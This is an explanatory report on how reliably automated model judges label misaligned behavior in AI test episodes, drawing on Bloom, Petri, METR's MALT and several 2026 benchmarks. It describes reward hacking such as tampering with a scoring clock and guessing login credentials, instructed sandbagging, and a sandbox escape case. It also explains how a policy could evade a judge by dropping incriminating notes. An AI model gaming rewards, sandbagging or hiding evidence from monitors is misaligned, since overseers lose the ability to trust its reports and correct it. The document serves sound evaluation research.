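# How reliable are automated judges that label misaligned behavior in generated episodes?

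## How a generated episode gets its label

AI developers often study a model's behavior by testing it in scenarios that other models generate. One language model, the auditor, writes or steers the scenario and plays the people and software in it. The model under test, the target model, responds. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it for a trait such as deception, resistance to shutdown or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth). The transcript contains the messages, the target model's tool calls (commands that search files, run code or send email) and their results. One complete run of this process is an episode.

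Developers count the judge's verdicts to report how often a model misbehaves. They also turn the verdicts into rewards during training, so that the model learns to produce episodes the judge labels as acceptable. The central question about automated judges is whether an error rate measured for reporting still holds during training. It may not, because training changes the episodes the judge has to label.

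### From a behavior description to a score

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs an evaluation in four stages: understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Each evaluation starts from a seed, a configuration file that contains a description of the behavior to measure, any example transcripts, the choice of models and settings such as conversation length. One behavior the researchers measured is "delusional sycophancy", in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of steering the conversation back to reality. For this behavior, they supplied two real-world examples and set the length at five turns.

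In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and the examples, then explains how the behavior appears and why it matters. The later stages reuse this explanation, partly so that the models running the evaluation don't refuse to take part. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt (the standing instructions given to the target model before the conversation) and an example of how the behavior might appear. In one scenario, the user might believe they can communicate telepathically with their pet. In the rollout stage, the auditor writes the system prompt and the user's first message, then improvises the rest in response to the target model. If the scenario includes tools, the auditor also makes up their output. The rollout ends when the target model shows the behavior or the turns run out.

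The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior was present. It also scores secondary qualities, such as whether the scenario was unrealistic or the target model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. In a newer version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model by default writes both the scenario and the rubric, which describes what scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10 mean for the behavior. Researchers can edit the result.

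Gupta and colleagues count an episode as showing the behavior if it scores 7 or higher. The share of episodes that reach this cut-off is the elicitation rate, Bloom's headline number. A cut-off is convenient, but a one-point difference in scores can change the rate greatly. Suppose the target model humors the telepathic pet owner for three turns and then gently suggests talking to someone. A judge might reasonably give that a 6 or a 7, and a hundred such episodes would produce an elicitation rate of 0% if they all scored 6 and 100% if they all scored 7. Under the newer rubric, a cut-off of 7 would also fall in the middle of a band. Bloom can report the average score instead, which avoids the sharp jump but makes it hard to tell a few severe episodes from many mild ones.

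The judge often has information that an ordinary observer would lack. In Bloom's sabotage benchmark, the target model has a legitimate task and a hidden harmful one, and the judge knows both tasks and that the transcript came from Bloom. Gupta and colleagues point out that this leaves the judge far better equipped than a monitor looking for unspecified malicious activity. A judge that does well under these conditions could do much worse without that information.

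For a published comparison, a developer uses the labels to calculate each model's rate of misaligned behavior. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs a model through many episodes, gives each a numerical reward and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. The judge's score can serve as the whole reward, its flag can trigger a penalty that lowers the reward from another source, or the developer can exclude flagged episodes from the update. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes alignment training environments with their own graders. It also describes separate model-based raters that label samples of training episodes so that staff can monitor the run.

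### Petri and broad exploration

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) helps researchers find behaviors to measure, whereas Bloom requires them to know the behavior already. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025, has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

A Petri audit begins with a seed instruction in plain language, often no more than a paragraph. The auditor uses it to draft the system prompt, invent a user and any tools, and converse with the target model. Anthropic explained at the launch that the auditor can also roll the conversation back to try a different approach, or write the start of the target's reply. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds, conversations of up to 30 turns, and 38 scoring dimensions. The judge scores each dimension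 from 1 to 10. Petri therefore scores each scenario it is given for many behaviors, whereas Bloom generates many scenarios for one behavior.

Rollbacks leave several branches in one transcript, and the judge reads all of them, including those the auditor abandoned. The judge writes a short justification, citing particular messages, for every dimension it scores above 1. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to look first at the dimensions that measure audit quality, such as whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario, because the other scores from a failed audit are noise.

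Neither tool estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models. Their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out a behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. A Bloom rate is likewise specific to the seed that produced it, and Gupta and colleagues ask anyone citing a rate to include the seed configuration.

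### Why a model does the reading

The main argument for automated judges is the number of episodes to label. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviors, with three suites of 100 episodes for each combination, or 19,200 episodes in total. The benchmarks took a few days to devise and generate. The second version of Petri produced 362 transcripts for each target model (181 seeds, each run once by each of two auditors), and three judges scored every transcript.

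Episodes in which a model uses tools are also long. Transluce, a research organization that builds software for analyzing transcripts, says a single episode can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In one case study, the UK's AI Security Institute analyzed 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long.

Keyword search is a simpler way to automate labeling, but it easily misses cases. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find episodes in which a model had refused to carry out a cybersecurity exercise. The search found a few cases, but manual review showed that models phrased refusals in many ways, and some plain refusals contained none of the keywords. A language model given a written definition of refusal could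 handle that variety. The guide still recommends that researchers read a sample of transcripts themselves and deliberately include rare categories in it.

### Act, violation and intent

A label such as "deceptive" combines three separate judgments: what the target model did, whether that broke a rule, and whether the model meant to do it. A judge can get some of these right and still get others wrong.

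Judges sometimes get even the act wrong, although the transcript records it. Dubois and colleagues report that judges sometimes claim to have found content that is plainly absent, and recommend making the judge cite the relevant lines. Some acts are also hard to establish by reading. Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom a poor fit for questions of objective correctness, such as whether code works or whether the target model completed a task, because the judge may lack the ability to tell. This matters particularly for honesty, because a judge that cannot tell whether code works also cannot tell whether the target model's claim that it works is false.

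Scenarios often leave their rules vague, which makes it hard to judge whether an act broke one. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no credentials. The model learned to guess common ones, such as "admin" with the password "admin123". Anthropic treats this as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed, but it adds that model-based classifiers often cannot tell whether something in these environments should count as a hack. A person who knew exactly what the model did might also hesitate, because the task was impossible by legitimate means.

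Intent is even harder to judge. The same system card describes an outside partner's test in which Fable 5.1 worked inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox. The partner classed this as a borderline case. Anthropic rated its severity as low, partly because the model had not hidden its actions and did not seem to be probing for weaknesses, and remarked that models without clear boundaries will use whatever tools they have. These judgments are inferences from the record. Even when the record includes the target model's written reasoning, that reasoning may not match the model's behavior, and Petri has a dimension for this mismatch.

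Rubrics often combine the three judgments into a single score. *Scorer*, a page of Petri's original documentation, includes a dimension for whether the target model "intentionally deceives its user at its own initiative". A high score therefore requires a misleading statement, an intention to mislead and the absence of any instruction to do so. Another dimension covers hallucinated inputs, where the target model treats something it never received as real. If a model reports the contents of a file it never opened, the report could count as deception or as a hallucinated input, depending only on whether the judge thinks the model meant to mislead.

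One remedy is to leave intent out of the definition. *Petri Bloom* gives the example of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favor itself when it is supposed to judge neutrally, and includes an instruction to count any such preference "regardless of its justification". Gupta and colleagues had defined the same behavior as models "knowingly" choosing the options that favor them, so a judge could label the same transcript differently under the two definitions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also leaves intent out when it defines "overselling" as a coding agent suggesting that its work is more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. This is easier to check than intent, but it puts an honest mistake and a lie in the same category. That may be acceptable for a count of misleading reports, but much less so for a claim that a model is deceptive.

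### Measuring a judge's errors

How to measure a judge depends on whether a correct answer is available. Dubois and colleagues distinguish objective features, which a program or one careful reader can verify, from subjective ones such as harmfulness, where people often disagree and several must rate the same transcript. Many acts are objective features, while violation and intent tend to be subjective.

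When the correct label of each episode, its ground truth, is known independently of the judge, the basic measures of the judge's reliability are proportions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes contain misbehavior, and the judge flags 80 of these and 45 of the 900 clean ones.

- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving episodes that the judge flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the remainder, here 20%.
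- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean episodes that the judge flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.

Only 80 of the 125 flags are correct, which gives the judge a precision of 64%. Precision would fall if misbehavior were rarer, even if the judge stayed the same. These percentages also don't show where the errors are. A 20% miss rate could come from random errors or from a blind spot, a recognizable kind of misbehavior that the judge never catches.

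All of these numbers change with the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more misbehavior but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving episode scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. If two misbehaving episodes score 9 and 6, and two clean ones score 7 and 2, the misbehaving episode scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even with a high AUROC, the developer can still get poor labels by choosing a bad cut-off.

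Without ground truth, researchers compare the judge with human raters. For scores on a scale, they often use a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which replaces each rater's scores with their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the same ordering, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse ordering. Gupta and colleagues used this measure to check Bloom's judge against 40 hand-labeled transcripts. A constant offset between judge and human doesn't affect the rank correlation. A judge that scores every episode two points below a human would correlate perfectly with that human, but with a cut-off of 7 it would fail to flag every episode that the human scored 7 or 8.

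For yes-or-no labels the natural measure is the share of episodes on which two raters agree, but that number flatters them when misbehavior is rare, since two raters who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater flagged episodes at their usual rate but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Take two raters who each flag 10% of 1,000 episodes and agree on 90% of them:

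| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First rater passes | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

By chance, both would flag an episode 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is low because, as the table shows, each rater confirms only half of the other's flags. A rater who never flagged anything would also agree with either of them on 90% of the episodes, but with a kappa of 0.

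## Agreement between judges and human raters

In most recent comparisons, judges agree substantially with human raters, in some cases nearly as much as two people agree with each other. This agreement justifies using a judge in place of a human rater only if the episodes people labeled resemble the ones the judge will label later, and if the people labeled them correctly.

### Small samples and favored judges

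After settling on the instructions for Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 judge models score them (12 according to their appendix). The transcripts covered 12 behaviors, including blackmail, sycophancy and self-promotion, and came from many combinations of auditor, target model and conversation length. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75.

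Forty transcripts leave considerable uncertainty. To estimate it, statisticians usually convert a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

because z has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of items. With r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.29 and its standard error is 0.16. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.97 to 1.62, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.75 to 0.92. An adjustment for ranked data would widen this slightly. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives about 0.57 to 0.86.

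Gupta and colleagues refined the judges' instructions by correcting mistakes they saw Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 make, which they acknowledge probably helped those two models come out on top. Opus 4.1 was also the best of 11 candidates, and the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. The researchers also picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores. Telling a 2 from a 9 is easier than telling a 5 from a 6, so a sample with mostly similar scores would probably give a lower correlation.

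Bloom's headline number depends on whether a score reaches 7, so the researchers also sorted scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high bands. In a few cases, one score was low and the other high. Gupta and colleagues examined these cases and found no systematic error. The disagreements came from jargon-heavy transcripts and different readings of borderline behavior. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviors, with only three or four transcripts for each, so a judge could fail completely on one behavior and still earn a good overall correlation.

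Small samples also cause problems when researchers set a pass mark. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer-service agent with a business reason to deny customers something they are owed, such as a refund. The judge reads the dialogue alongside the facts of the case. If it reports a lie, it must quote the false claim, and a program checks that the agent wrote those words. Two people independently labeled 60 items and then settled their disagreements. The researchers used half of the items to develop the judge's instructions and labeled the other half only after finalizing those instructions.

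To pass, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on each half, and no more than 15% of its lie verdicts could disagree with the human labels. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only two of five candidates to pass, with kappas of 0.815 and 0.883 over both halves. The other three fell short only on the development half. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.638 there and 1.000 on the held-out half, where all five judges scored well above 0.70. With 30 items, changing one verdict moves kappa by roughly 0.07 to 0.09, so Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the threshold by about one item.

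### How close judges come to people

Whether a kappa of 0.7 between a judge and human raters is good depends on how well the raters agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for a benchmark that checks chatbot replies against nine rules. A reply breaks a rule if, for instance, it flatters the user, claims to have human experiences or offers the chatbot as a replacement for human company. Six people labeled 90 replies, with two people labeling each one. The pairs agreed on 88.9% of replies, a kappa of 0.76. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, a kappa of 0.71.

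A second study, which used 180 new replies, 20 for each rule, was less favorable to the judges. Agreement between people was 0.73, while agreement with people was 0.65 for Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. As with Bloom, the researchers had rewritten the rubrics until one judge's verdicts matched their own reading. In this study that judge was Opus 4.6, which may explain part of its lead.

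Agreement also varied widely between rules. Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 97.5% of the replies checked for fabricated personal information, such as a claim to have a body or a hobby. On flattery, people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but all three judges agreed with them only 65–70% of the time. Each rule had just 20 replies, and an observed rate of 18 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

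The three judges agreed with one another about flattery much more than they agreed with people. On the benchmark's full set of replies, the kappas between pairs of judges for this rule ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, while their kappas with people ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. The judges appear to apply a similar standard for excessive praise that differs from people's. A developer who validated one judge against another would therefore see good agreement and miss their disagreement with people.

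Most generated episodes are much longer than a single chatbot reply. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used longer records, from AI models playing a three-dimensional version of *Among Us*, a game in which two secret "imposters" kill the other players and lie about it in meetings. Two of the researchers labeled the imposters' behavior step by step in 48 games, using what became a list of 23 kinds of deception, such as faking a task or inventing an alibi. A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, then searched the game logs for the same 23 kinds. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.792 between the two researchers and 0.709 between the judge and people.

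The judge had unusual help identifying intent because the game software made imposters attach a private note to many actions, stating their purpose. In one note, an imposter planned to fake a mission "to blend in and avoid suspicion". Without such notes, a judge reading an ordinary episode might see only an agent standing at a control panel.

GPT-4.1 mini controlled every player in those 48 games. Ahn and colleagues also tested the judge on two games played by Qwen3.6-27B. People agreed with each other more on these games, at 0.827, but the judge's agreement with people dropped to 0.623. The four other judges also did worse on the new games, with GPT-5.4 falling from 0.609 to 0.315. Two games are far too few to estimate the size of the drop, but the result is still directly relevant to training, because a policy partway through training is also a different model from the one whose episodes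 people labeled.

The following table compares the kappas from the two projects.

| Labeled material | Between people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 90 replies | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Huang and colleagues, 180 replies | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Huang and colleagues, the 20 of those replies that tested for flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Ahn and colleagues, 48 games played by GPT-4.1 mini | 0.79 | 0.71 |
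| Ahn and colleagues, 2 games played by Qwen3.6-27B | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The judge is Opus 4.6 in the *EUDAIMONIA* rows and Qwen3.6-27B in the game rows. On the two larger collections with the best results, the judge scores 0.05 to 0.08 lower than human raters. The gap is much wider for flattery and for the second player model, and pooled figures would hide both of these wider gaps.

### Single acts and long logs

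Judges do best when they only need to find one recognizable act. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their tasks, for example by altering files they should have left alone. Programs compute seven of the benchmark's 11 measures, and a judge reads the agent's logs for the other four. To check the judge, three people labeled 200 runs, and the researchers took the majority vote as correct.

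Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge overall, agreed with the majority 96.5% of the time on whether the agent had read the right files, 93.5% on wasted computing resources, and 92.5% on unnecessary changes to the computing environment. It agreed only 72.0% of the time on whether the agent had followed its instructions, and the two other judges did slightly worse. Do and colleagues attribute this to the length of the logs. The judge has to follow all the actions from start to finish and work out their combined effect to decide whether an agent met its instructions.

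These are raw percentages, not kappas, so they don't correct for chance agreement, which is high when violations are rare. Averaged over the benchmark's 30 combinations of task type, agent software and model, Gemini 3 Flash flagged only about 6% of runs for wasting resources. If the 200 labeled runs had a similar mix, a judge that never flagged anything would match the human labels about as often as the 93.5% reported. The result for file reading is much more convincing because the judge flagged about half of the runs, so always giving the same answer would be right only about half the time. The judge flagged about 41% of runs for failing to follow instructions, so always answering "no violation" would be right about 59% of the time, and 72.0% agreement is a modest improvement on that.

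Many alignment evaluations require a judge to track what an agent's actions accomplish together. In a sabotage episode, for example, a dozen tool calls might each look harmless but together complete the hidden task. A judge that reliably detects whether an agent opened a file may still miss what that accomplished.

Loosely defined behavior is hard to judge even in short dialogues. In the customer-service benchmark, the judge was originally asked whether the agent had used pressure or urgency. Its answers disagreed with the human labels in about a third of cases, so the researchers stopped using those answers in their verdicts. They could do without them because their main measure, whether the agent made a false statement about a written policy, was much easier to check. A developer who wants to measure manipulation has no substitute that is as easy to check.

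### When the human labels are the problem

Ahn and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people closely enough to replace human annotation at scale. This is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce their two raters' annotations. The agreement is weaker evidence that the judge catches most deception, because two raters can agree and both be wrong.

Suppose 100 episodes contain deception, and 20 of these are so subtle that both the human rater and the judge miss them. If both flag the other 80, they agree on all 100, yet each has a miss rate of 20%. Such shared errors are likely because the rater and the judge read the same transcript and lack the same information. For example, if a target model claims to have tested some code and the transcript doesn't show whether it did, both may assume it did. A higher kappa or a larger sample would not reveal these errors. To find them, researchers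 need evidence from outside the transcript, such as a record of what the model actually did or a secret instruction they gave it.

The choice of raters matters too. Both raters in the game study had built the game. Ahn and colleagues chose them because outsiders would struggle to connect raw logs to particular deceptions, and they report that the second rater's labels were available for only ten of the 48 games. They later asked a doctoral student unfamiliar with the project to study five games and devise their own categories. Of the 23 original kinds of deception, eight matched one of the student's categories exactly, 11 overlapped with broader or differently drawn categories, and four, all rare in the games, had no counterpart. The student clearly saw much of the same behavior but divided it up differently. High agreement between two of the game's developers is therefore weak evidence of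 how other people would label it.

Researchers can also make agreement look better by leaving out the hardest cases. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used GPT-5 Nano to label model responses as deceptive or not, based on the question, the model's written reasoning, its answer and a reference answer. They checked the judge against 22 human annotators on 231 items. For deceptive responses, its precision was 0.944 and its sensitivity (recall) 0.889. Together with the figures for non-deceptive responses, these imply a kappa of about 0.75.

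The annotators could also answer "Unclear", and the 231 items exclude those cases. The judge had no such option, and its rubric required it to label a response non-deceptive when the evidence was insufficient. Unclear responses therefore count as non-deceptive in the deception rates that Asad and colleagues report, but are excluded from the judge's measured accuracy.

The sample also had a different mix of cases from ordinary use. The precision and recall imply that people considered about two thirds of the responses deceptive. If only 5% were deceptive and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about three in ten of its flags would be correct. GPT-5 Nano's agreement with three other judges using the same rubric was also limited, with kappas of 0.39 to 0.63 on a separate sample of 600 responses.

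The annotators and the judge also used different definitions of deception. The researchers told the annotators not to infer intent and to call a response deceptive if it would leave the reader with a false impression. The judge's rubric required evidence that the model was deliberately misleading someone. A one-sided answer with no sign of a motive could therefore be deceptive under the annotators' definition but not under the judge's. The high agreement suggests that the two definitions usually gave the same label in this sample, but it can't show that the judge recognizes intent, because the annotators did not assess intent.

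People can also be swayed by how a response is written. In a second task, Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of responses that the judge had flagged as deceptive and asked which was more likely to influence their own thinking. In 47 comparisons, the annotators had a preference and the model had reported different levels of commitment to the two responses. They chose the response with the higher commitment in 37 of these. This task measured persuasion rather than labeling errors. But if a persuasive style also makes people less suspicious, human labels will be least reliable for the most skillful deception.

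### Intent as a category

Establishing what a model knows beforehand can help avoid guessing at its intent. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* first asks the model what the policy entitles a customer to, with no customer present and nothing at stake. It scores the later dialogue for deception only if the model answers correctly. If the model then denies the entitlement, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

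The check covers only one fact, the customer's entitlement. An agent might admit that the customer is owed a refund but invent a fee or a deadline, and the researchers wouldn't know whether the agent believed what it said. Of 613 lies that the judge counted when agents had a business incentive but no instruction to lie, about a third came from dialogues in which the agent disclosed the entitlement at some point. Some of those lies may have been about something the researchers hadn't checked.

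The usual way to test a security measure is with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and tries to cause harm without being detected. This works well when the harm is concrete. If the attacker's goal is to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, the testers can look at the server, and every copy that arrives without a flag is a definite miss. Most generated episodes have no such check, which makes it hard to test a judge that looks for "intentionally misaligned" behavior.

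Testers can check a judge's labels of intentional misalignment only against people's reading of the transcript. Suppose a coding agent leaves a password check out of a login page and writes in its notes that this will let it back in later. Nearly everyone would call that intentional. A red team trying to fool the judge would start by removing the note, and then people can't tell whether the missing check is sabotage or carelessness. If the judge passes the episode, nobody can prove the judge wrong. The harder the red team searches, the more of these ambiguous episodes it collects, and it learns little about how often the judge misses real cases.

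More careful human labeling wouldn't solve this, because a transcript doesn't fully reveal intent. A model can give the same wrong test answer because it doesn't know better or because it is hiding what it knows, so the correct label depends on which model produced the text and why. Red-team episodes are even harder to label because they often come from a mixture of human instructions, special software and a model simply doing what the testers asked.

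An imperfect judge can still be useful. Some episodes are clear, such as when an agent rewrites the program that scores its work and later, when asked, acknowledges that this was against the rules. A judge that flags such cases in real use gives developers examples to study and evidence that the behavior happens outside artificial tests. Developers can measure the judge's precision by reading the flagged transcripts. They also gain practice running monitors on large volumes of sensitive data, which they will need when they monitor for concrete harms.

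This defense assumes that nothing pushes episodes toward the judge's weak points, but training can. If a flag lowers the reward, the policy can avoid the penalty either by writing a proper password check or by keeping the vulnerability and leaving out the incriminating note. The developer can't tell from the reward alone which it has learned. Human raters might not notice the difference either, and training on human approval can itself teach a model to mislead its raters. Agreement measured on earlier episodes that still contained the notes doesn't establish how the judge will perform after they disappear.

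Even without training, human review makes it much easier to find false alarms than misses. If a judge flags one episode in a thousand, a person can read every flagged episode, but reading the other 999 as well would defeat the purpose of automation. A random sample of the unflagged episodes would contain few cases of rare misbehavior, perhaps none. To estimate the miss rate, researchers need episodes already known to contain misbehavior, such as those in MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts from the evaluation group METR.

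## Miss rates and false alarms on episodes with known labels

Researchers can obtain episodes with known labels by searching old transcripts for misbehavior and confirming each case by hand, instructing a model to misbehave, inserting a bad action into a clean transcript, or comparing an agent's claims with the final state of the software it was using. On these episodes, good judges catch most blatant misbehavior and flag few clean episodes. They do much worse on long transcripts, on behavior that leaves little trace in the text, and on cases that another judge has already flagged as suspicious.

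### Agent transcripts with confirmed labels

METR was already using judges to look for cheating in its evaluations but had no labeled data to test them on. So it built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of these, and the published results for judges use only those.

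The examples of reward hacking are 103 existing runs in which a model bypassed or ignored the constraints of its task without being told to. METR found them by searching for anomalous scores and words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from automated classifiers, and then checking each candidate by hand. In one run, the model was supposed to speed up a training script but submitted the untrained model as the result.

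METR found no natural cases of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in the same search, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, give up early or withhold answers, and to avoid getting caught. The model often revealed in its written reasoning that it was following instructions, so METR had a second model edit those remarks. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The plan to sabotage is still explicit in the edited reasoning, even though the mention of instructions is gone.

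Each judge read the transcripts in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10. The highest AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of clean runs, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. That cut-off produces roughly the number of false alarms METR's staff could review during an evaluation. If the test used all 103 natural hacks, the 95% interval for the 87% figure runs from about 79% to 92%.

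Error rates in actual use were similar. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which the model hacked 18 of 789 runs. The judge missed three of the hacks (16.7%) and falsely flagged about 35 of the other runs (4.6%), so only about three in ten flags were correct. On the programming problems in *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 as judge had the same miss rate but a false alarm rate of only 1%, and every miss was an ambiguous edge case.

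METR's judges also missed some obvious cases. In one task, an agent that had to make a program run faster replaced the scoring program's clock, cutting measured times by a factor of a thousand. The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and specifically ruled out "mocking timers" in its explanation. METR expects better instructions and stronger models to fix many such errors.

A judge can score well on average but do worse on agent transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six judges on 5,021 responses from six datasets, and the best AUROC on the combined data was 0.962. But fewer than a fifth of the responses came from MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long agent transcripts. On those two, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points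 lower. The datasets also differ in their tasks, types of hack and labeling methods, so length and tool use may not account for the whole gap. A developer who plans to judge agent episodes should still expect results closer to those on MALT and TRACE.

### When the judge needs the target model's reasoning

When METR hid the target model's written reasoning from judges, they became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but hardly any worse at detecting reward hacking.

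This is probably because reward hacking requires an action. If an agent tampers with a clock, the tampering is in its code, whatever its reasoning contains. Sandbagging may leave only a wrong answer or an agent that gave up early. In one MALT transcript, the model plans to "show some confusion about the results", make some errors and settle on a formula it knows to be wrong. Without that plan, the transcript looks like an honest attempt that failed. Some of MALT's sandbagging labels also cover behavior that may occur only in the reasoning, such as working out whether a task is a test.

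Few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. The sandbagging runs came from a model that was instructed to sandbag and stated its plans openly, so they probably exaggerate how much reasoning would help detect a model that sandbagged on its own initiative. Detection barely changed when METR rewrote the reasoning to be vague, shorter or in a mixture of languages. But this tested unusual wording more than concealment, because METR's example of vague reasoning still includes the words "should sabotage".

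Seeing the reasoning of the model being judged does not help every judge. In tests by Quan and colleagues, removing that reasoning lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, left GPT-5 Nano at 0.816 and raised the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. Perhaps the extra text distracts a small model or leads it to see the behavior as legitimate. All three judges did far worse when they saw only the reasoning, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66.

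Even a judge that reads both the reasoning and the answer cannot detect some cases. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines models that follow a misleading hint in a question. A judge that reads only the final answer misses 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledges it. Researchers know about the influence in those cases because they planted the hint, but a judge reading one transcript would find no admission of it.

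### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a test from 1,505 pairs of responses, or 3,010 samples. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one misbehaves, so a judge can't score well by flagging suspicious topics. The samples fall into three categories:

- Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code.
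- Sycophancy and bias cover cases where a cue, such as a supposed answer key, leads a model to a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the cue.
- Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is checked. In one example, the request asks for academic references and mentions that nobody will verify them, and the model invents some. Two experts had to agree on each of these labels.

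The miss rates of 22 judges ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Judges that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), but differences in false alarm rates account for only about 29% of the variation in miss rates. Some judges were worse than others on both measures, so switching to a better judge can reduce both kinds of error, which changing a judge's cut-off cannot do.

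Error rates also varied by type of misbehavior. Judges missed safety violations least often, and requiring them to quote evidence for a flag reduced misses further. But that requirement also sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because a judge looking for a suspicious line will often find one. For sycophancy, judges missed many cases and raised few false alarms, and requiring evidence helped little. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue's influence is often spread across the whole response, leaving no single sentence to quote.

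They then tried to improve a small judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by training it on 153,581 labeled examples. The examples covered safety violations and sycophancy, which are easy to produce in bulk, but not specification gaming, which is hard to collect because each case depends on a particular loophole. The table shows the judge's error rates before and after training on the full set.

| Test material | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
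|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations in code (type in training data) | 59% | 0% | 29% | 2% |
| Sycophantic answers (type in training data) | 54% | 17% | 5% | 16% |
| Specification gaming in code (new type) | 49% | 70% | 35% | 7% |
| Specification gaming in written answers (new type) | 33% | 35% | 11% | 2% |

After training, the judge recognized insecure code almost perfectly, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 70%. Its false alarm rate on the same material fell from 35% to 7%, so training had mainly made it less likely to flag code. It also became slightly better at telling gaming samples from clean ones, as the gap between the percentages it flagged grew from 16 to 23 points.

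This makes sense if the judge learned the signs of particular faults instead of a general idea of misbehavior. Insecure code might insert a user's text into a web page without checking it first. A program that games its tests might have no such flaw, so a judge trained to find security holes might miss it. When the researchers trained the judge only on sycophantic answers, it missed just 7% of the gaming in code but flagged 89% of the clean samples.

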